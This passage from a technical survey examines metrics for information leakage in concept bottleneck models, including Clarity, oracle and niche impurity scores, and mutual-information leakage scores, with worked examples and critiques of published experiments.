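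Precision doesn't count the concepts a model misses, so an explanation with three correct attributes gets a perfect score even if the bird has 28. Panousis and Marcos intend this, since a useful explanation need not be exhaustive. The sparsity term is a bigger problem because it is a proportion. A sparsity of 0.9 means 31 active concepts out of 312, but for DN-CBM it would mean 615 out of 6,144. Clarity is therefore a poor way to compare models with concept lists of very different lengths.

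The published comparison lists a Clarity of 0.63 for a standard CBM, but this is the harmonic mean of its precision and accuracy alone. Including its sparsity of 0.94 in the formula gives 0.71, which is close to the best new model's score.

In a user study, 50 people each saw the active concepts for 30 images and rated how likely the model was to be right. Average trust in a model had a correlation of 0.97 with its Clarity, 0.94 with its precision and −0.47 with its accuracy. Leaving sparsity out of the Clarity formula gave the same correlation with trust. The reported significance levels correspond to only eight models, too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. The negative correlation with accuracy suggests that people did not place the most trust in the models that were most often right.

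### Irrelevant Concept Contribution

A concept can be true of an image but irrelevant to the prediction. Debole and colleagues describe an earlier way to test for this by restricting a model to concepts known to be irrelevant and measuring the accuracy it retains. The digit experiment with "is 4" and "is 5" used this method. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) introduced Irrelevant Concept Contribution, a measure of leakage based on how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a model's decisions.

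De Santis and colleagues published an explanation of how the version of VLG-CBM that looks for every concept in every image correctly identified a Great Grey Shrike. Of the total score of 6.25, 0.88 came from the absence of a "large black spider". The photograph contains no such spider, so this concept would count as accurate, and the explanation is short enough to read. But the absence of a spider is no reason to prefer a shrike to any other bird. The absence of red shoulders contributed 1.80 and is more reasonable evidence, because some birds do have them.

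Schoen and colleagues used the measure to compare bottleneck designs, training strategies and ways of reaching a decision. They report that models can match the best image-classification accuracy on common datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively. If so, designers can avoid irrelevant concepts without losing accuracy. Someone must still decide which concepts are relevant to each class, and a relevant concept can also leak information, as "black wings" does when its exact value separates crows from ravens.

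## Oracle and niche impurity scores

If the exact "black wings" value reveals the species, it usually reveals other concepts too, because species also differ in their beaks, tails and bellies. An evaluator can look for this extra information by testing whether the "black wings" value predicts each of the other concepts better than the true wing label does. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) based two measures on this idea: the oracle impurity score (OIS), which tests each learned concept separately, and the niche impurity score (NIS), which tests groups of concepts together.

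### Why disentanglement metrics misjudge correlated concepts

Similar metrics already existed in disentanglement learning, a neighbouring field that trains networks to describe images by independent factors such as an object's size, colour and rotation. These metrics are highest when each learned value relates to only one factor. That is reasonable for independent factors, but not for the features of real birds, which are not independent of each other.

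The mutual information gap (MIG) illustrates the problem. For each true factor, it finds the two learned values that carry the most information about that factor, then divides the difference between those amounts of information by the factor's entropy. The ideal result is 1. In the earlier example of 100 birds, black wings and black tails have a correlation of 0.6. If a hard CBM labels every bird correctly, the wing value carries 1 bit about the wings and the tail value carries 0.28 bits about them, so the gap is 0.72. If black wings and black tails always occurred together, the gap would be zero, even though the model made no mistakes.

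Alshami and colleagues use a similar gap to measure purity in their 2026 benchmark. They calculate how closely each learned concept agrees with each true one, then compare the best match for each true concept with the second-best. A perfect model of correlated concepts therefore has lower purity than a perfect model of unrelated ones, so purity values from different datasets are not comparable.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also objected that disentanglement metrics generally require a single number per concept, which rules out vectors, and that some require a way to generate images with chosen factor values. They added that the metrics can miss information hidden in small differences between values.

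### The purity matrix

Both problems with correlated concepts and with vectors disappear if the evaluator measures how well one concept predicts another and uses the true labels as the baseline. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split the test images at random into 80% for training and 20% for scoring.
2. For each learned concept *i* and each true concept *j*, train a small network to predict the label of *j* from the learned value of *i* alone.
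3. Calculate the network's ROC AUC on the remaining 20%, and write it in row *i*, column *j* of a table. This table is the purity matrix.
4. Repeat the process with the true labels as inputs instead of the learned values. The result is the oracle matrix.

The diagonal of the purity matrix records how well each learned concept predicts its own label, and the other entries record how well it predicts the other concepts' labels. For the 100 birds, the oracle matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, because the true wing label predicts the tail label with a ROC AUC of 0.8.

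The small networks have one hidden layer of 32 units and can take either a vector or a single number as input. The method also works for models that learn concepts without labels, if the test images have labels. The evaluator pairs the learned value and true concept with the highest ROC AUC, then repeats this with those that remain. Most of the computation comes from the number of networks. With 112 concepts, each matrix has 12,544 entries, and each entry needs its own network.

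### The oracle impurity score

OIS measures the distance between the two matrices:

OIS = (2/*k*) · ‖purity matrix − oracle matrix‖

Here *k* is the number of concepts, and the vertical bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two ROC AUCs normally differ by at most 0.5, so the factor 2/*k* keeps the score between 0 and 1.

If two concepts, "black wings" and "long beak", are unrelated, the oracle matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. Suppose the learned concepts predict their own labels perfectly, but the wing value also predicts the beak label with a ROC AUC of 0.9. The purity matrix then differs from the oracle matrix in only one entry, by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the norm of the difference is 0.4 and OIS is (2/2) × 0.4 = 0.4. A model that labels every concept correctly for the 100 birds has an OIS of 0 because its purity matrix equals the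 oracle matrix, so correlations between the true labels don't raise the score by themselves.

OIS is twice the root mean square difference between the entries, so a single bad entry affects the score less as the number of concepts grows. If the same 0.4 difference were the only one among 112 concepts, OIS would be 0.007. An evaluator who wants to know which concept to distrust should look at the individual differences.

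OIS squares those differences, which removes their signs, so it counts missing information the same way as excess information. Suppose a model of the 100 birds has a perfect tail value but a wing value that is pure noise. The noise predicts both labels with a ROC AUC of 0.5, whereas the true wing label would reach 1 for the wings and 0.8 for the tail. The shortfalls of 0.5 and 0.3 give an OIS of 0.58, although noise cannot leak anything. Positive differences off the diagonal indicate leakage, and negative ones on the diagonal indicate a badly learned concept. A score of 1 requires both faults, with every learned value predicting all the concepts except its own.

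As Parisini and colleagues point out, OIS also cannot measure leakage about the task. In the model that tells crows from ravens using only "black wings", the concept's value identifies the species, but OIS is 0 because there is no other concept to predict.

### The niche impurity score

Information can also be spread over several concepts so that no single concept reveals it. Suppose the "red belly" and "long beak" values each contain a hidden 0 or 1, and a bird has a black tail exactly when the two digits match. The two values together then determine whether the tail is black, even though either alone may be useless for predicting it. OIS would miss this because it uses one learned concept at a time.

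NIS is meant to detect such cases. The name comes from ecology, where a niche is a part of the environment that supports a particular form of life. The niche of a true concept is the set of learned concepts associated with it, and everything outside the niche should carry no information about it. The steps are:

1. Calculate the correlation between every learned concept and every true concept, ignoring the sign. For a vector, use the highest correlation of any of its numbers.
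2. Choose a threshold β between 0 and 1. The niche of a true concept contains every learned concept whose correlation with it exceeds β.
3. Hide the niche, predict the true concept from the learned concepts outside it, and calculate the ROC AUC. This is the niche impurity of that concept.
4. Average the result over all concepts, and then over values of β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

A score of 0.5 is supposed to mean that concepts outside the niche reveal nothing, and a score of 1 that they reveal everything. NIS needs only one classifier, with two hidden layers of 20 units, so it takes much less compute than OIS when there are many concepts.

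The published definition mistakenly describes the classifier in step 3 as the result of masking the concepts *outside* the niche, which would leave the niche itself as the input. A perfect model of unrelated concepts would then score near 1 instead of 0.5. The surrounding explanation makes clear that the input should be the concepts outside the niche.

The open-source library *concept based xai* (Kazhdan, 2022) follows the intended version and sets the concepts inside the niche to zero. It does not retrain the classifier afterwards, so the result depends on what zero means in the model, as it does for deletion curves. The library also rescales each image's predictions to add up to 1 across all targets. This suits mutually exclusive classes, but a bird's score for "black wings" should not fall because the bird also has a black tail.

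### Why NIS can rise without leakage and fall with it

Unlike OIS, NIS does not subtract the value that the true labels would give. The effect is easy to calculate for two concepts that are each present in half of the birds, assuming an ideal classifier and no sampling error.

Suppose a model labels all 100 birds correctly, and its tail value has a correlation of 0.6 with the true wing label. While β is below 0.6, both learned values are in the niche of "black wings", so no values are left outside it to predict the wings, and the ROC AUC is 0.5. Once β exceeds 0.6, the tail value is outside the niche and predicts the wings with a ROC AUC of 0.8. NIS is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, although the model leaks nothing.

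Noise has a similar effect. Suppose two concepts are unrelated, but the model gets each of them wrong for one bird in ten. The wing value then correlates with its own label at only 0.8. When β is above 0.8, the wing value is no longer in its own niche, so the classifier can use it to predict the wings with a ROC AUC of 0.9. NIS is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. The score is above 0.5 because the wing value predicts its own label, not because the concepts are impure.

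Suppose the model of the 100 birds now leaks. Its wing value is 1 for birds with both black features, 0.6 for those with only black wings, 0.4 for those with only a black tail, and 0 for the rest. Its tail value is the same except that the 0.6 and 0.4 are swapped. Every value is still on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%, but each value now fully determines the other concept's label. The leak raises the correlation between the tail value and the wing label from 0.6 to 0.85. This keeps the tail value inside the niche, and so hidden from the classifier, over a wider range of thresholds, and NIS falls from 0.62 to 0.58 despite the leak.

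| Model of two concepts | Leakage | OIS | NIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts, no errors | none | 0 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated concepts, 10% errors | none | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Correlated concepts, no errors | none | 0 | 0.62 |
| Correlated concepts, each value reveals both | severe | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Subtracting the NIS of the true labels would not solve the problem, because the leaking model would then have a negative score. OIS ranks the two correlated models correctly, but its value of 0.14 in the second row is entirely due to missing information.

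### A test with hand-built impurities

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on values they had constructed, so they knew how much information each value contained. They generated 3,000 cases with five mildly correlated yes/no concepts and represented each concept in two ways. In the clean version, a concept had a random value between 0.95 and 1 if it was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slices, one for every combination of the other four concepts. A value just above 0.95 meant that the concept was present and the other four were absent, while a value just below 1 meant that all five were present.

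Anyone who knows the code can read all five concepts from a single impure value. The researchers compared their scores with four disentanglement metrics: MIG, SAP, R⁴ and DCI disentanglement. SAP and R⁴ test whether one learned value predicts each factor much better than the other values do. DCI disentanglement tests whether each learned value matters for only one factor.

| Measure | Better when | Clean values | Impure values |
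|---|---|---|---|
| OIS | lower | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| NIS | lower | 66.25% | 72.36% |
| SAP | higher | 48.74% | 48.83% |
| MIG | higher | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| R⁴ | higher | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| DCI disentanglement | higher | 99.99% | 99.50% |

OIS and NIS both distinguished the two versions. Among the disentanglement metrics, only DCI differed statistically significantly between them, by less than half a percentage point.

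MIG fails partly because the researchers estimated mutual information with a histogram of 20 bins, each about 0.05 wide. All 16 slices of a range fell into essentially the same bin, which removed the hidden information before MIG could measure it. With fine enough bins and enough data, MIG would drop to about zero for the impure values, but it would still penalise true correlations.

OIS also missed most of the hidden information. True labels this correlated predict each other with a ROC AUC of about 0.58, while an ideal network could predict every concept perfectly from any impure value. That would give an OIS of about 75%, more than three times the measured 22.58%. The slices are only 0.003 wide, and the small networks apparently could not learn to separate them. On dSprites, the dataset of simple shapes, scores were stable once the networks had at least 32 hidden units for OIS and 16 for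 NIS, but a stable score can still be too low if the information is hard to extract.

Under the intended reading, the NIS of the clean values should be 50%, because they contain no information beyond the labels. The true correlations alone would produce about 63% even with an ideal classifier, which accounts for most of the measured 66.25%.

### Spurious backgrounds and failed interventions

The researchers next looked for impurities that a trained model had picked up by itself. They took dSprites with independent concepts and gave each of the eight classes its own background shade in 75% of the training images. They then trained one CBM on these altered images and an identical one on the originals.

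The CBM trained with shaded backgrounds was better at the task on validation images like those it was trained on. On the original test images, both models predicted the concepts with similarly high accuracy, but the CBM trained with shaded backgrounds predicted the class poorly, even though the concepts completely determine it. This CBM also had a higher OIS and NIS. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that its concept values also encoded the background. Neither score measures background information directly, so the result supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The result does show that the scores can reveal a problem that concept accuracy misses.

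They then compared two CBMs on dSprites, one that passes concept probabilities to the label predictor and one that passes logits. The two had similar concept and task accuracies, but the logit model had higher OIS and NIS. Correcting randomly chosen concepts raised the task accuracy of the probability model and considerably lowered that of the logit model. If a wing value contains information about the tail, correcting the wing can change what the label predictor infers about the tail.

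The two models also used different substitute values for corrections. To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers trained two logit CBMs with the same kind of encoder but different label predictors. The larger label predictor had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and the smaller one had layers of 8 and 4. Corrections helped the model with the larger label predictor but harmed the other model, which again had the higher impurity scores. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, the different substitute values, but two pairs of models are too few to establish how reliably the scores predict the effect of interventions.

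In another experiment, shrinking a CBM's encoder or label predictor raised its OIS and lowered its concept accuracy, and shrinking the encoder had a much larger effect. The researchers attribute the rise in OIS to small models storing extra information in their concepts. But OIS also counts missing information, so the loss of concept accuracy must explain some of the rise.

### Supervision and decorrelation do not guarantee purity

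The same study compared methods with different amounts of supervision. CBMs that pass on probabilities had the lowest impurity on both scores, as expected of models trained on concept labels. Concept whitening also uses concept labels, and transforms a layer of the network so that its units are uncorrelated and line up with the concepts. It did much worse, with an OIS at least as high as that of methods without concept labels.

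This result fits Mahinpei and colleagues' earlier finding that removing correlations does not make concepts independent. Also, if the true concepts are correlated, forcing the learned values to be uncorrelated means their correlations no longer match those of the true concepts.

The ranking of methods stayed the same when the researchers made the true concepts strongly correlated, which they take as evidence that the scores are robust to correlation. This fits the definition of OIS. But the two-concept example shows that NIS values are not comparable between datasets, even if the ranking of very different methods is stable.

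The two scores also differed for disentanglement methods, which had relatively high NIS but lower OIS. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues explain that the values these methods learn do not align with the labelled concepts, so many values together predict a concept well even though each alone predicts little. An evaluator may reasonably call this a poor match with the labels, but it is not necessarily leakage.

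### Hard models and repeated runs

Parisini and colleagues tested both scores on hard CBMs, which they regard as free of leakage by construction. OIS was above zero on every dataset. It was about as high as for soft and logit models known to leak, such as the 3dshapes model whose accuracy fell to 32.6% when it received the true concepts. In these cases OIS could not distinguish models that leaked badly from hard CBMs.

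A hard model can have a non-zero OIS for legitimate reasons. If its encoder mispredicts some wings, the wing value predicts its own label less well than the true label would. If the encoder infers the wings from the tail, a hard wing value can carry more information about the tail than the true wing label does. For the 100 birds, a hard model that copied the tail prediction into the wing value would have an OIS of 0.28. However, Parisini and colleagues' own mutual-information measures were close to zero for their hard models, so excess information of this kind is unlikely to explain the results.

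Chance errors are a more likely cause. OIS squares the differences between the matrices, so positive and negative errors add up instead of cancelling. If the entries differ by about 0.05 at random, OIS is about 0.1 even for a clean model, and adding concepts does not reduce it. Errors of this size are realistic. The skin-lesion dataset HAM10K has 6,498 images, of which Parisini and colleagues used 10% for testing. An 80/20 split of the test images leaves about 130 for calculating each ROC AUC. Even if half of these show a concept, the standard error of the AUC for an unrelated predictor is about 0.05, and it is larger for rare concepts.

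OIS also varies by chance because each evaluation trains new networks. Parisini and colleagues found that repeated evaluations of the same model gave very different values. When they compared models with similar accuracy but different leakage, the confidence intervals for OIS were too wide to support a conclusion. OIS also followed intervention results less closely than their own measure of concepts-task leakage did.

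Averaging over repeated runs makes the score more stable but does not remove the upward bias. An evaluator can estimate that bias by calculating the oracle matrix twice with different random splits and treating one copy as a model's. The resulting OIS is due to chance, so a real model's score is informative only if it is clearly higher.

The results for NIS were worse. Parisini and colleagues rescaled it so that 0 means no impurity, and it was still high for hard CBMs on every dataset. In their pairs of models, it tended to be lower for the model that leaked more. However, they had only a few pairs, and in the earlier dSprites experiment NIS was higher for the model that responded badly to interventions. Whether leakage raises or lowers NIS therefore seems to depend on the model and the data. This fits the definition, since a leak can raise the score by making a concept outside the niche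 more informative, or lower it by moving that concept into the niche, where the classifier cannot use it.

### How a 2026 study uses the scores

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both scores to test whether a training penalty on excess information reduces leakage on CUB. The table shows the results as percentages for the version of the penalty that estimates mutual information directly. IntCEM is a CEM trained to respond well to interventions. The last column gives each model's OIS without the penalty, after the researchers removed a random half of the concepts.

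| Model | OIS, without → with penalty | NIS, without → with penalty | OIS with half the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, independent training | 3.77 → 3.69 | 65.15 → 64.89 | 12.31 |
| Soft CBM, joint training | 4.69 → 2.00 | 66.25 → 62.31 | 12.97 |
| IntCEM | 8.74 → 6.07 | 75.41 → 71.28 | 18.31 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 3.90 → 2.72 | 62.30 → 59.96 | 12.58 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 4.30 → 2.57 | 64.22 → 59.81 | 13.81 |

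The penalty lowered both scores for every model, but the first row suggests that the scores don't measure the amount of leakage. The encoder of the hard, independently trained CBM never learned from the species labels and passes on only 0 or 1, yet this model's OIS is almost twice that of the soft CBM with the penalty.

The last column raises a similar doubt. An incomplete concept set encourages leakage under joint training, but independent training does not reward the encoder for storing the missing information. Yet the independent model's OIS more than tripled, much as the soft CBM's did, so something other than leakage must have caused most of that rise.

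The soft CBM's scores without the penalty, 4.69 ± 0.43 and 66.25 ± 2.31, exactly match those of the clean hand-built values in the 2023 experiment, including the uncertainties. A CBM trained on bird photographs is very unlikely to reproduce four numbers from an artificial dataset by coincidence. Until someone repeats the measurement, the apparent improvement from 4.69 to 2.00 is not reliable evidence that the penalty helps.

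The result for IntCEM is more convincing. Its OIS fell by 2.67 points, with reported uncertainties of only 0.30 and 0.23, and its initial score was well above the hard model's. But part of the drop could come from better concept predictions, since the penalty also raised IntCEM's concept accuracy from 95.4% to 95.9%. Publishing the signed differences between the two matrices would show how much of the improvement was a reduction in excess information.

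## Leakage scores based on mutual information

OIS needs a trained network for every pair of concepts, and it cannot detect extra information about the task. Parisini and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating mutual information directly. For each concept, their concepts-task leakage (CTL) score compares what the learned value and the true label reveal about the answer:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

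Here ĉᵢ is the learned value of concept *i*, cᵢ is its true label and *y* is the task label. Dividing by H(y) expresses both amounts as fractions of the uncertainty about the task label. On CUB, H(y) is about 7.6 bits. If the learned value for "black wings" provides 3 bits of information about the species and its true label can provide at most 1, the CTL is at least (3 − 1)/7.6, or about 0.26.

The interconcept leakage (ICL) score does the same for a pair of concepts, using the normalised mutual information introduced earlier:

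ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)))

For the 100 birds, the true wing and tail labels have a normalised mutual information of 0.28. A hard CBM that labels every bird correctly has the same value, so its ICL is 0. In the leaking model, whose wing and tail values each reveal both labels, the normalised mutual information between those values is 1, so the ICL is 0.72.

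Both scores set negative differences to zero, because a learned concept that carries too little information is badly learned rather than leaking. The pure-noise wing value, which had an OIS of 0.58, therefore scores zero on both.

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over all pairs of concepts. These averages can hide a single concept with high leakage. If one of 112 concepts has a CTL of 0.26 and the others have a CTL of zero, the overall CTL is only 0.002, so an evaluator should also look at the individual scores.

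### A worked example

Parisini and colleagues illustrated leakage with a task whose answer is "yes" when at least one of two concepts is true (*y* = c₁ OR c₂). The concepts are independent, and each is true half the time. The model's values for the first concept were distributed much like its labels in a hard CBM, but more like the answer in a soft CBM with weak concept supervision.

The answer is "yes" three times out of four, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. The answer is certain if the first concept is true, but 1 bit of uncertainty remains if it is false, because the answer then depends on the second concept. On average, half a bit remains, so the first concept's true label provides 0.311 bits of information about the answer, or 0.384 of its entropy.

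Suppose the learned value of the first concept is 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, with a different value for each combination of the two concepts. It is always on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. But it also encodes the second concept, and therefore determines the answer. Its normalised information about the answer rises from 0.384 to 1, which gives a CTL of 0.616. If the second learned value encodes only its own concept, the model's overall CTL is 0.308. The first learned value has an entropy of 2 bits, the second has 1 bit, and they share 1 bit, so their ICL is 1/√2 = 0.707.

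Because the ICL formula is symmetric, the pure second concept has the same ICL as the first, so ICL does not show which of the two leaks. Comparing each learned value with the other concept's true label, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, would identify the leaking concept, because the first value contains 1 bit of information about the second label, while the second value contains none about the first label.

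CTL and ICL also overlap. If the first value contained only the information needed to determine the answer, it would have three levels instead of four. Its CTL would still be 0.616, and its ICL would still be 0.408, because information about the answer is partly information about the other concept.

Neither score measures whether each value is assigned to the right concept. A model that swapped the two concepts would score zero on both, although its concept accuracy would be only 50%.

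### Nearest-neighbour estimates

Learned values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and sorting them into bins can erase a leak, as it did for MIG. Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger (KSG) method, which needs no bins. For two concept values, it works roughly as follows:

1. Plot every test image as a point, with one concept's value on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis.
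2. Around each point, draw the smallest square that contains its three nearest neighbours.
3. Count the points in the vertical strip that is as wide as the square (*a*) and in the horizontal strip that is as high as it (*b*).
4. Average log₂(3*N*/(*ab*)) over all points, where *N* is the number of images.

The exact formula replaces the logarithm with a similar function that corrects for small counts. With 1,000 images and two unrelated concepts, each strip typically holds about 55 points, so the estimate is close to zero. If each strip holds only 10 points, images that are close on one concept are usually close on the other too, and the estimate is 4.9 bits.

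The method was designed for continuous values. Task labels and hard concepts produce many points at the same position, so they need a version that handles ties. The ICL formula also uses entropies, and the entropy of a continuous value depends on its scale and can be negative. For example, a value spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has an entropy of −1 bit. ICL is therefore guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only for discrete values. An evaluator can test an implementation by multiplying all the learned values by ten, which should leave the score unchanged.

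Replacing negative differences with zero also creates a small upward bias, because it removes only the negative errors. If a clean concept's estimates have random errors of about 0.05, its score averages about 0.02, compared with about 0.1 for OIS. In practice, neither CTL nor ICL differed significantly from zero in hard CBMs on any dataset, whether the true concepts depended on each other weakly or strongly.

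Mutual information is harder to estimate for vectors, because in a space with 16 or more dimensions even a point's nearest neighbours are usually too far away to reveal much about its surroundings. The estimation error depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the information in a yes/no label from the information in a vector would give a difference that includes estimation error as well as leakage.

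### Comparing two models

Parisini and colleagues propose a cautious rule for deciding whether model A leaks more than model B. Either both scores must be higher for A with high statistical confidence, or one must be higher for A while the other is statistically compatible between the models. If one score is clearly higher for A and the other is clearly higher for B, the comparison is inconclusive.

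Two models' values for a score can be compatible even when they really differ, because the uncertainty can be large when there are few test images. The rule then relies entirely on the other score. The rule worked well on the three pairs of models described earlier, which had nearly the same accuracy but very different intervention scores. In every pair, the leakier model had clearly higher leakage scores. The individual scores also showed, for example, that one concept in the dSprites pair leaked about equally in both models, while others leaked much more in one of them.

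*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains a group of models with a penalty that encourages their concept values to differ. A model could reduce this penalty by storing extra information in its concept values. On a dataset of animal photographs, the concept values were more diverse, but the leakage scores CTL and ICL were no higher.

### Agreement with the intervention score

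To validate the scores more widely, Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit CBMs with six to nine levels of concept supervision on each dataset. They then correlated each leakage score with the intervention score, which measures how far accuracy falls short of the reference after all concepts are corrected. The three synthetic datasets each came in two versions, one with little or no dependence between the true concepts and one with strong dependence:

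| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weak dependence | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strong dependence | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, no dependence | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strong dependence | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, no dependence | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strong dependence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

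CTL had a higher correlation than OIS on all eight datasets. Its correlation was statistically significant on all eight, compared with five for ICL and three for OIS. The paper states that CTL and ICL both systematically outperform OIS, but the table supports this only for CTL, since ICL did slightly worse than OIS on three datasets. All three scores also did worse when the true concepts depended strongly on each other, as they usually do in real data.

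A correlation of 0.84 means that CTL accounts for about 71% of the variation in the intervention score, and one of 0.49 means about 24%. These figures are hard to interpret because the intervention test can miss leaks, so even a perfect measure of leakage would not correlate perfectly with the intervention score. If a model has a high CTL and a perfect intervention score, either CTL is wrong or the test missed the leak.

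The benchmark measures lost task accuracy, which also favours CTL. The researchers conclude from the correlations that task leakage is usually more prominent than interconcept leakage, but the benchmark would hardly detect a leak that had no effect on the answer.

Another difficulty is that the models differed mainly in concept supervision. Weak supervision increases leakage, but it can also make concepts less accurate, so any measure that changes with supervision would show some correlation. Reporting the correlation for concept accuracy alone would indicate how much the leakage scores add. The matched pairs partly address this objection, but there are only three.

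Espinosa Zarlenga shows that a model can leak information and still respond well to interventions. He gave a hybrid CBM 22 labelled bird concepts and 500 unlabelled units, and trained it to predict accurately when the true concepts were supplied. After several corrections, it was more accurate than an independently trained CBM that received all 22 true concepts, so it must have used information beyond those concepts.

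Skirzyński and colleagues test for leakage more directly by rounding a model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1. Rounding corrects no concept errors, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the label predictor was using information in the exact values. On concept sets that were chosen or labelled automatically, rounding lowered accuracy by about as much as supplying the true values did. For a CBM with machine-labelled concepts, supplying all the true concept values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Comparing CTL with the drop caused by rounding would be a better test of the score, because concept errors would not affect the benchmark.

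### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues next used CTL and ICL to investigate why models leak, and found that weak concept supervision was one cause. Leakage fell as λ, the weight on concept supervision, rose, but it levelled off above zero. Raising λ further eventually interfered with learning the task. With λ at 10, 20 or 50, models trained on TabularToy exceeded 90% task accuracy in only three of five training runs. On 3dshapes, leakage in soft models rose again. An evaluator can therefore use the scores to find a useful range for λ, but more supervision is not always better.

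Leakage also depended on whether the concept values were probabilities (soft models) or logits. The two kinds of model leaked about equally under weak supervision, but stronger supervision reduced leakage less in the logit models, and their minimum leakage was higher on every dataset. The researchers call probabilities and logits over-expressive because they can carry more information than yes/no labels need.

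To test the effect of missing concepts, the researchers removed some concepts from five datasets and trained soft CBMs at three levels of supervision. By their comparison rule, leakage increased in 14 of the 15 cases. Under weak supervision, the models leaked enough to keep their task accuracy almost unchanged, but under strong supervision their task accuracy fell.

Part of the increase may come from averaging. If a model leaks the same total amount through 22 bird concepts instead of 112, its overall CTL is about five times higher. Reporting the sum as well as the average would show whether total leakage also rose.

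The last cause of leakage was an overly simple label predictor. The researchers gave soft CBMs a linear label predictor and added interactions between concepts to the task. Leakage increased in seven of nine cases, and strong supervision generally did not prevent it. The encoder can compensate for the predictor's lack of flexibility by computing the interactions itself and storing the results in the concept values.

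In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in models that classify news articles from their text and images. They replaced the linear label predictor with one that learns a curve for each concept and adds up the results. CTL fell from 0.208 to 0.145 and the error in the concept values halved, while task accuracy stayed at about 98%.

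The leakage scores cannot distinguish an incomplete concept set from an inflexible label predictor, so an evaluator still needs the earlier check with several label predictors.

### Separate measures for concept embedding models

In a CEM, the label predictor receives a vector for each concept. Parisini and colleagues could not subtract the true label's information because of the estimation error in high dimensions, so they compared CEMs with each other using three averages:

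- *task information*, I(vᵢ; y)/H(y), is how much each concept's vector reveals about the answer;
- *interconcept information*, I(vᵢ; cⱼ)/H(cⱼ), is how much it reveals about the true label of another concept;
- *self-information*, I(vᵢ; cᵢ)/H(cᵢ), is how much it reveals about its own label.

CEMs with more task information in their vectors had higher task accuracy, whereas concept accuracy was unrelated to task accuracy. The vectors for a single concept also clustered clearly by the task's answer. These results support the view that much of CEMs' accuracy comes from leakage.

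More supervision reduces interconcept leakage in ordinary CBMs. In CEMs, raising λ or the rate of random corrections during training increased self-information, as intended, but it also increased interconcept information, which was less expected. CTL and ICL scores calculated from the CEMs' concept probabilities instead of their vectors fell with more supervision. An evaluator who checked only the probabilities would therefore conclude that leakage was decreasing, even though the vectors contained more information about other concepts.

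When the true concepts are correlated, some of the rise in interconcept information comes from more accurate concept vectors rather than leakage. A vector that represents "black wings" more accurately will also predict a black tail better, just as the true wing label does. This explanation does not apply to the versions of dSprites and 3dshapes with independent concepts. Estimation error could still contribute to the rise, because nearest-neighbour methods may extract information more easily from tightly clustered vectors.

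The researchers also built a score for alignment leakage, the extra task information in the vector that matches the true label. For images with black wings, the matching vector is *v*⁺, and for the rest it is *v*⁻. The score is

[task information in *v*⁺ when it matches − when it does not] + [the same difference for *v*⁻]

The alignment leakage score ranges from −2 to 2, and zero means no alignment leakage. On TabularToy and CUB, the two datasets with alignment leakage, the score was higher at high supervision and high rates of random correction. Because this score compares vectors of the same size, it avoids the largest source of error, but the matching and non-matching groups can still differ in the number of images.

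### Information beyond all the true concepts

CTL examines one concept at a time. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead ask how much the learned values together reveal about the answer to someone who already knows every true concept:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

*c* and *ĉ* stand for all the true labels and all the learned values, respectively. To estimate the two entropies, an evaluator trains one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the true concepts and learned values together. Each classifier's average log loss on held-out data estimates the remaining uncertainty. If the losses are 1.2 and 0.7 bits, the estimated leakage is 0.5 bits.

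This measure detects only leakage that makes up for missing concepts. If the true concepts determine the answer, no uncertainty remains for the learned values to reduce, so the measure is zero for every model. In the OR example, it is zero although the first concept has a CTL of 0.616. It would also be zero for the leaking 3dshapes model described earlier, and for any CBM trained on all 112 CUB concepts.

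*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines task leakage as a related quantity, I(Y; X | C), the information about the answer that is in the image but not in the true concepts. This depends on the data, not on any trained model, so it is better understood as the most that a model could leak under the previous definition. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing their measure by it to get the share of the missing information that a model recovers.

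Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. Some input features determined the true concepts, and the rest leaked into the concept values and influenced the answer, so moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage. The researchers tried 30 leakage levels with 500 to 10,000 cases, 500 or 2,500 features, and 50 or 200 concepts.

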